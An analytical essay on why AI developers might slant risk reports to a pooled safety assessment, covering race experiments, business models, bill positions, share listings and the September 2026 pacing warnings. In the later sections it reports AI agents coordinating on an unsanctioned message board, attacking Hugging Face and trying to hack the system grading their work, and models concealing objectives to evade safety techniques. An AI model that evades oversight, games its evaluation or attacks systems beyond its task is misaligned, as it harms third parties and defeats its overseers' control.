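Like Gan's model, these race models contain no risk reports. They show, on their own assumptions, when a lead makes a competitor willing to slow down or invest in safety. They only suggest that a competitor unwilling to slow down would also lie to avoid a delay. That inference is plausible, but managers can cut a testing budget with a single decision, while they need willing staff to write a false report. The recent models described here also have only two players each, so none includes both a close second and a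 distant laggard. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Each participant played the role of a company competing against one other company.

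In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

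The winner could also lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing the earnings.

The planned comparison showed no effect of maximum risk, with participants choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference. One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages and regressions both show more Unsafe choices at 10%.

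The findings about position come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest result was that, other things equal, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent's last move was Unsafe. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise the same person's chance of choosing it from 50% to 57%. This result only just reached statistical significance, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step behind was instead estimated to lower the odds of choosing Unsafe again. The paper's title therefore states the finding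 more firmly than the data allow.

The rules of the game also gave players who fell behind a reason to take risks. Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent did, and only players who won or tied could suffer the setback. A player with no hope of catching up could therefore choose Unsafe every round at no risk. AI developers who fell behind would not have the same reason, because a real catastrophe would harm them too.

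Even with these limits, the experiment suggests refining the simple prediction about laggards, because a laggard may exaggerate the danger of the leader's model while taking more risk with its own. The experiment bears only on the risk-taking, since participants had no way to make claims about each other. Suppose a laggard skips a month of testing to catch up, and its private estimate of its own model's risk rises from 2% to 4%. If it repeats last quarter's report of 2%, it understates the risk.

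The players' strong response to their opponent's last move also suggests that a developer's rank may matter less than what it sees its rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their regressions don't isolate cause and effect. But if developers behave like the players, one company that visibly cuts corners could make the others, including the leader, less careful.

### When the order changes, or nobody knows it

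The R Street Institute says five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead. If a lead usually lasts three months, a company whose launch is held for three months loses its whole turn, and a company that launches just before a three-month pause leads for twice as long. Release timing might then predict misreporting better than rank does. A company that has just launched a model would exaggerate risk to get a pause, while one about to launch would understate it.

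Frequent changes in race position also give companies a reason to agree on neutral rules in advance, since a strict standard that blocks a rival's model in March may block their own in June. This helps more with writing the rules than with applying them, because by the time a company files a report, it knows which model the group is judging and when its own next launch is due.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race in which nobody knows any capabilities, even their own, is at least as safe as one in which each side knows only its own. Without any of this knowledge, each competitor has an even chance of being behind and can't tell whether cutting corners would help. AI developers usually know their own unreleased models but have to guess about everyone else's, so each acts on where it believes it stands.

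If two companies each believe the other is ahead, both have a trailing company's reasons to understate the risk before a pause and to exaggerate the danger of the other's model. If each believes it is ahead, both have reason to exaggerate the risk to get a pause. Their reports might therefore agree because both companies have made the same mistake about the race, and the group could take this for agreement about the danger.

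Such mistakes can last for years. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union hoped to discourage the United States by appearing far ahead. The US Air Force believed the United States was behind, and the country built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An AI developer that inflates its model's abilities to make its lead look unbeatable could also cause its rivals to speed up.

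## How does a developer's business model change the direction?

Two developers with equally capable models can lose very different amounts from the same delay because they earn money in different ways. Five kinds of firm have a stake in a pooled assessment, and each has its own commercial reason to slant its report.

| Kind of firm | Examples | What a finding of high risk does to revenue | Predicted report |
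|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model company | OpenAI, Anthropic | Delays its main product, but may also restrict cheaper open-weight competitors | Understates for its own model, overstates for open-weight models |
| Diversified platform | Google, Meta | Delays AI features while advertising income continues | Weak bias in either direction |
| Open-weight developer | Mistral, Alibaba, Zhipu | May end its way of releasing models | Understates for its own model and for the technology |
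| Chip or cloud seller | Nvidia | A hold moves orders between customers; a pause cuts them | Understates for the technology, with little reason to shade for any one model |
| Firm that builds on others' models | Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | Interrupts its supply or raises the price | Understates for its suppliers' models |

A closed-model company keeps its models on its own servers and charges for access. If it holds back a new model, it can keep selling access to the old ones, but it still has to pay for computing power. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its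 S-1*, so a hold of a few months would hurt it without threatening its survival. A pause only on training would cost it less, because it could use the idle chips to serve paying customers.

Closed-model companies also compete with models that anyone can download for free. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wonders whether OpenAI and Anthropic will rethink some of their guardrails as Chinese open models take customers. If they loosen those guardrails, they have a reason to understate their own risk. They could instead press for rules on the open models, which would give them a reason to overstate their competitors' risk.

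A diversified platform has more to protect than a specialist. Suppose the specialist is worth $1 trillion and the platform $4 trillion, a hold would cost each of them $10 billion, and a catastrophe would wipe out both. Leaving rivals aside, the specialist's private threshold for a hold is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the platform's is 0.25%. The platform can also outlast a specialist that runs short of money during a long pause.

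Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing AI developers. While chips are scarce, pausing one developer frees chips for the others. A cap on computing power, however, would limit Nvidia's sales.

Firms that build on other companies' models need a steady supply. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. A start-up with a single supplier would be more exposed to a loss of supply than either company. Firms that build on others' models know little about the dangers of a model they did not train, so their reports would contain less evidence, except on misuse by their own customers.

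### Why open-weight developers are specially exposed

Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline within hours of the government's order in June 2026. An open-weight developer could not have complied this way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Users can also remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

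An honest estimate therefore has to cover all the years the model might stay in use. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe in each year of use. If its developer withdraws it after two years, the total risk is about 2%. If copies circulate for ten years, the total is nearly 10%, unless defences improve in the meantime. Once copies are circulating, the developer also cannot watch how people use the model and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, so it has to get the estimate right before release.

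Many safety rules assume that a developer can shut a model down, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and report incidents. A closed-model company can do all of this, but an open-weight developer can do none of it for copies that run on other people's computers. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down. Amendments limited that duty to copies under the developer's control, but open-weight developers still feared liability for what people did with other copies.

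An open-weight developer has the most to lose from a hold before release. After release, a hold can take little away, because nobody can recall the model and many users never paid for it. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, both told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The developer therefore has its strongest reason to understate the risk when the group is deciding on the first release, which is also the only time the group's decision can have its full effect.

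According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing, while Beijing seeks international influence through open models. Some of these developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. A developer with state support can survive a hold that would ruin a start-up, but it may still understate risk to protect its market share. An American-led pool would also have no obvious way to enforce a hold on a Chinese developer.

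### Positions on the bills

Companies' positions on legislation offer only a rough, indirect test of these predictions, because a company can believe the danger is grave and still oppose a bill it thinks is badly written.

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Besides the shutdown duty, it required outside audits and let the state sue over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped those parts and relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after that state's governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

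If firms had acted only on commercial interest, all five kinds would have opposed SB 1047, because it would have added costs and legal risk for the largest models and uncertainty for everyone who used them. Closed-model companies would have supported the two disclosure laws, since they already published much of what the laws require, while open-weight developers would have opposed both laws. Closed-model companies would also have welcomed the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026, as long as it bound their rivals. Open-weight developers and chip sellers would have opposed the slowdown, and platforms would have been unenthusiastic.

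| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Slowdown proposal (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against (miss) | Supported the final version | Backed part of it |
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour (miss) | Supported | Supported the final version | Proposed it |
| Google | Opposed | – | – | – |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against | Opposed an early version through a trade group | Opposed (miss) |
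| xAI (Elon Musk) | Supported (miss) | – | – | Supported |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | Opposed |
| Start-up founders | Opposed | – | – | – |

A dash marks a position left out of the count. Meta counts as a platform for the slowdown but as an open-weight developer for the three state bills, because it was then releasing its Llama models for download.

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Meta objected in its own letter that the bill would discourage the release of open models. More than a hundred start-up founders signed a letter opposing it, organised by Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. On the slowdown, *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman backed at least the outside evaluators, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen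 Huang of Nvidia argued that companies should "run as fast as possible" and brake only if they felt unsafe. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) likewise finds that Western developers of the most capable models favour limits, while open-weight advocates are much less keen.

Closed-model companies, platforms and Nvidia all signed the White House accord of September 2026, so signing it doesn't distinguish one business model from another. They all signed perhaps because voluntary commitments impose little burden on them.

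The predictions match 13 of the 17 positions. Guessing that every company would oppose every proposal would have matched nine. The difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because the predictions came months or years after the positions, and a few companies supply most of the entries.

### Where the predictions fail

Musk's support for SB 1047 is the most striking exception to what a developer's business model would predict. His company xAI was young and behind its rivals, but it was training models large enough for the bill to cover, and it had published the weights of its Grok-1 model five months earlier. Musk called the bill "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass it, and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. He was also suing OpenAI at the time, and a rule that slowed every leading developer might have helped xAI catch up, but xAI would have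 had the same duties as its rivals and fewer staff to meet them. Sincere belief explains his position more simply, and it also fits his reply of "Dario is right" to Amodei's proposal two years later.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same business model, yet they differed on both California bills. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its leaders' beliefs could explain this support, but so could its commercial interests. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Supporting a safety bill therefore helps its brand, and opposing one would damage it. OpenAI sells to a broader public and had less of a reputation for safety to protect.

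OpenAI probably resisted SB 53 more because of who made the rules than because of what they required. In its letter to Newsom, it asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of compliance with state rules. OpenAI supported New York's law once it had moved close to California's, but still called for a national standard. A company that sells in many jurisdictions can save money under a uniform rule even if that rule is no weaker.

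Meta's opposition to the slowdown fits its position in the race better than its business model. Its advertising income would have supported it through a pause, but a pause would also have kept it behind the leaders. This one case suggests that race position matters more than business model when the two predict different responses.

### Accusations between competitors

Open-weight developers have been the bluntest critics of their competitors' warnings. Uljan Sharka runs Domyn, the company that the European Union chose to build an open-source frontier model. In September 2026 he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety and said he was comfortable seeing the word in print. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) reports his argument that the technology has plateaued and that the companies train their models to produce the frightening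 behaviour. In his view, talk of doom props up their valuations before they sell shares, and a delay would give them time to build AI that matches the hype.

Sharka's company sells systems that customers own and control, in direct competition with the companies he accuses. This interest does not make him wrong, but he offers little evidence beyond his years of building such systems, which he calls "digital books" that do what people tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their fears come from private tests and from models he has never seen. His claim that models have plateaued is the easiest to check, and it is false, because models, including open-weight ones, have kept improving quickly. It may still be an honest mistake.

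Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral argues, by contrast, that the safety debate obscures failures in how companies develop and deploy powerful systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If he is right, the remedy is to hold the companies responsible to account, and new limits on every developer, including Mistral, would not address the problem. That conclusion suits Mistral, but the break-in at Hugging Face gives it some support because OpenAI's own controls failed there.

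### The House chairs and Chinese models

Closed-model companies have a matching interest in alarm about open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and consulted developers of the most capable American models. The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

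One of their most alarming claims rests on a competitor's report. In September an American frontier developer, which the foreword does not name, reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer rated the model's ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This finding supports the warning but doesn't confirm the comparison with Mythos Preview. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and repeat the test.

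The chairs warn that removing Chinese open-weight models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They advise barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American models that companies can download and adapt. American open-weight developers would gain most, since they would lose their cheapest competitors and might receive public support. Closed-model companies would gain customers who chose a paid service instead, but well-funded American open models could undercut them just as Chinese ones do now. Nvidia would sell chips for training the replacements. Cloud companies would gain less, because some Chinese models already run on servers in the United States, including the Qwen models Airbnb uses.

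Businesses that use Chinese models would pay for the change, as Chinese industry experts said in August in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026). They also called the inquiry politically driven. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the matter, but DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests that the costs are real.

The House report also cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. If those findings are correct, a closed model can create risk beyond its developer's own service, because some of its abilities reappear in models that nobody can withdraw. A closed-model developer that assesses only the misuse of its own service therefore understates the risk of the release.

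### What a share listing does to a risk report

Selling shares to the public gives a developer a legal reason to disclose danger and a financial reason to play it down. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a materially false statement or a misleading omission in offering documents. Lawyers therefore prefer to list many risks, because omitting a known danger may lead to a lawsuit, while a warning that never comes true seldom does.

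Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or about 28%, compared with about 15% for SpaceX. The risk section has more than four times as many words as the one in Meta's filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The filing also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

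The State of AI, an online publication, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence while doing so set the company apart, but that a prospectus is different because it carries legal liability. Liability makes the filing more credible than a speech, but only on matters the law covers. The risk factors concern losses to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else.

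The central passage is also cautious. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its statement that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks without adequate safeguards. That statement would be true whether the chance were 0.1% or 25%. Amodei, the company's chief executive, has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz reads the filing as downplaying both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal business as possible. Mills calls it unusually candid. Both judgements are reasonable, because the filing lists far more dangers than investors are used to but describes the largest in milder terms than Amodei has used. The mild wording also counts against Sharka's argument, because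 a company that thought doom raised its share price would have had good reason to describe the risk more strongly.

After the offering, bad news can lower the company's share price. If a company worth $1 trillion announces that a dangerous test result will delay its next model, and its shares fall 5%, shareholders lose $50 billion in a day. Employees who own shares also lose money, including some who run the tests. Anthropic's structure gives its managers some protection. Its founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the company's legal form requires it to balance profit against the public benefit. Outside shareholders could not easily remove managers for accepting a delay, but they could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise money and keep staff.

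The same investors give a developer a reason to worry about its rivals' models. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its own business by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A listed developer may therefore want a reckless rival stopped, but it may also want the public to hear less about the risks that both companies' models pose.

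In a pooled assessment, a listed company would have to tell its competitors if its main product was likely to face a three-month hold. That information would be very valuable to anyone trading the company's shares, so its lawyers might well advise a vaguer report.

Some findings of danger are good news for investors. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, the company said that it had done so, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Crossing the threshold signals greater danger, but it is also what Anthropic's investors are paying for, since Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's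 business plan. The day before the second amendment, Anthropic had said in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's answer to a pooled assessment that week would therefore have depended on which of the two it was asked about.

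## Were the developers' warnings of September 2026 overstated for advantage?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies warned that their own technology was advancing too fast. These warnings are the closest precedent for reports to a pooled assessment, although they were made publicly and not to a pool. Companies with a great deal of money at stake described a high risk and called for a delay that would also bind their rivals. Critics saw a scheme to limit competition, while defenders replied that the executives had held the same fears for years.

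Outsiders can't observe what an executive believes, but they can look for facts that would be more likely if the warnings were sincere than if they were a strategy. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely, then learns that an executive did something that six in ten sincere executives would do but only one in ten strategic ones would. The odds of sincerity are then six to one. Much of the evidence in this dispute would be equally likely in either case, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

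### Amodei's essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is the speed of AI progress. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

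His other reason is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading its work. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

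He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each leading company; Anthropic committed itself at once | Outsiders could check safety practices, training methods and incidents from inside the company |
| Democratic coordination | Leading companies in democracies, with government help where the law stands in the way | Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
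| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Limits would reach further, if governments could verify compliance |

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

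Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Their access would make a later promise about pace easier to check, but it does not slow Anthropic's research. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that this access would restrain the company much. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties.

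Critics could also point to Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A leading developer that expects to lose little from a coordinated pause would want one even if the risk were modest, so its request is weaker evidence of how much danger it sees than a request to delay only its own model would be. But Amodei also needed to persuade competitors who feared losing ground, and a sincere advocate would have told them the same thing.

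### What the other executives agreed to

Sam Altman replied the same day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would give independent evaluators the same access. He named no limit on progress and no date, and promised more details soon.

Elon Musk's "Dario is right" contains no commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, which leaves the decision to governments. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, which falls short of an agreement. The executives had endorsed slowing down but left open by how much, who would decide, and what would happen if a rival refused.

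President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The White House has its own stake, because AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth and the president has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to Silicon Valley's success.

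### Escaping ruinous competition

*How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the companies might gain. Customers can switch from one chatbot to another at almost no cost. When Doctorow asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their supplier raised its prices, all of them said they could change supplier with a click. A company that spends heavily on a better model therefore benefits only until a rival releases the next one, and no company can stop spending.

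The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete, but Doctorow says that such an agreement would be illegal and that customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which he puts only four months behind the American leaders. The government might permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models if the companies persuaded it that superintelligence threatened everyone. He notes that large technology firms have colluded before, for instance by secretly promising not to recruit one another's engineers.

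Some invented figures show why the agreement would be attractive. Two companies each sell $10 billion of AI services a year and spend $8 billion training the next model, which leaves $2 billion in profit. If only one stops training, it loses 90% of its sales to its rival and makes a profit of $1 billion, while the rival makes $11 billion. If both stop, each makes $10 billion. Neither company would stop alone, and each would be tempted to break an agreement to stop, but both would gain from an agreement that a government enforced.

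Companies in this position would find frightening claims useful whether or not they believed them. But two sincerely frightened companies would also refuse to stop alone and would ask for a rule that bound both. The race gives companies a motive to exaggerate, but the motive alone can't show that any of them did.

The truce would also be worth less in practice than in the example. If models stopped improving and customers could still switch easily, the companies would compete mainly on price, and their profits would fall unless they fixed prices too. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments in its computing contracts. The truce would also have to include companies that don't want it. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, observes that Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of such a cartel and that fierce competition seems to come naturally to technology executives. If Meta kept improving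 its models while the others slowed down, it would take their customers.

Doctorow is less convincing when he calls the technology a "word-guessing program" that could never become dangerous, since such programs broke into Hugging Face. His economic argument doesn't depend on that claim, because companies could exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

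Washington Examiner columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for what the companies are doing. He calls big business "the father of the regulations", with no need to capture what it already controls. His complaint has some force because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for their own models.

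The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause by June, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent one. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

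If the warnings were a ruse, they at least addressed a real legal problem. Within eight days of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging an agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

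The breadth of the antitrust exemption that companies request is better evidence of their motives than the fact that they request one. Companies that only want time for safety work need permission to agree on how long to test a model or on a limit to automated research, while companies that want to compete less would also like to discuss release dates, customers and prices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors about this in November, and one of the answers it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. If that is right, a sincere company loses little by accepting a narrow permission with officials present. The breadth of the companies' request therefore counts somewhat against them, although lawyers often ask for more protection than their clients need.

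The lawsuit might produce better evidence than any of these arguments. If it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal messages, they could compare what executives told the public with what they told each other, as investigators did at Boeing.

### Elections and share listings

The Associated Press report suggests that the companies had more immediate goals. Congressional elections were just over five weeks away, and the largest AI companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market while investors were nervous. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. When the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September and called for a pause, the companies used the attention to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

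Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporter that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in warfare. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, also sees the warnings as misdirection, and complains that the executives talk as if they were "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger" that someone else should prevent.

Misdirection only partly explains Amodei's essay. ABC News lists uncontrolled hacking by AI agents among the subjects that the talk of future threats pushed aside, but Amodei gave such an incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down and acknowledged that similar, less severe ones had happened at Anthropic. A more pointed suspicion would be that he chose a competitor's worst failure as his main example, though he added that every company should act as if the failure had been its own.

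The share listing was a less clear motive for raising alarm than the report implies. Talk of immense power may attract investors, but talk of a slowdown threatens the growth they are paying for. Anthropic's prospectus, published six weeks after the essay, described catastrophic risk in much milder terms than Amodei had used elsewhere.

The campaign also seems to have continued after the elections and Anthropic's stock market listing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed a follow-up by Amodei on 2 December, a month after the elections and two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The follow-up sets out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such an essay would no longer have served a campaign aimed only at voters and first-day investors, though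 Anthropic still has shareholders and a new Congress to consider.

### What a limit on the frontier would protect

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like* that the standard model of regulatory capture doesn't apply here, and Cowen (2026) agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. In that model, an industry uses its regulator to keep newcomers out while it goes on selling. A limit on the most advanced AI would restrict the leading companies. It would do almost nothing to keep small firms out, because a company a year behind could carry on until it reached the limit.

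The proposal for democratic coordination also includes common safety standards, which could impose fixed costs that small firms can't afford, like the rules described earlier that raise rivals' costs. Carney's complaint is strongest against these standards, and Doctorow's is strongest against the limits on pace, which would work more like a cartel among the leading firms than a barrier to new ones. Tabarrok and Cowen respond well to the charge of "capture", but not to every charge of self-interest.

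Cowen's own explanation is rivalry. He draws on a forthcoming history by the journalist Kevin Roose, which describes how Amodei, Altman and Musk each came to believe the other two could not be trusted with extremely powerful AI. All three already have plenty of money, and Cowen thinks each sincerely believes the world would be best off if his own company won. He writes that they worry about safety, but more about losing.

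On this account, the executives believe their warnings, which also happen to serve their interests. If so, each developer in a pooled assessment would rate its rivals' models as more dangerous than its own. Penalties for lying would not correct this bias, because each developer would believe its ratings.

One of Alexander's three arguments against the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events lend this some support. In June the government had reacted to fears about Anthropic's models by stopping Anthropic alone, so by September Amodei knew that alarm could lose his company its newest product. The September warnings brought a lawsuit and an insult from the administration, along with a set of voluntary commitments. But the developers may still have hoped for a better result, and companies sometimes adopt bad strategies.

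### Whether the claims were true

The facts behind the warnings are easier to check than the developers' motives. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), whose findings OpenAI did not control, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted" is colourful, but he did not invent the scale of the attack or the cooperation between agents.

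His claim that progress had accelerated across the industry conflicted with Google DeepMind's account. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. OpenAI's records also suggest faster progress. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

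The remaining forecast, about the botnet, covers March to September 2027. Amodei wrote that a swarm "could" be capable of this and attached no probability, so if no such botnet appears in that period, that would not show that he exaggerated. If he had given a probability, such as 20%, his record over many such predictions could at least be compared with those of other forecasters.

### Fears older than the companies

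Warnings made before the speaker had anything to sell are the hardest to explain as strategy. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. In a podcast that July he worried that competing organisations might neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan has a similar structure. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

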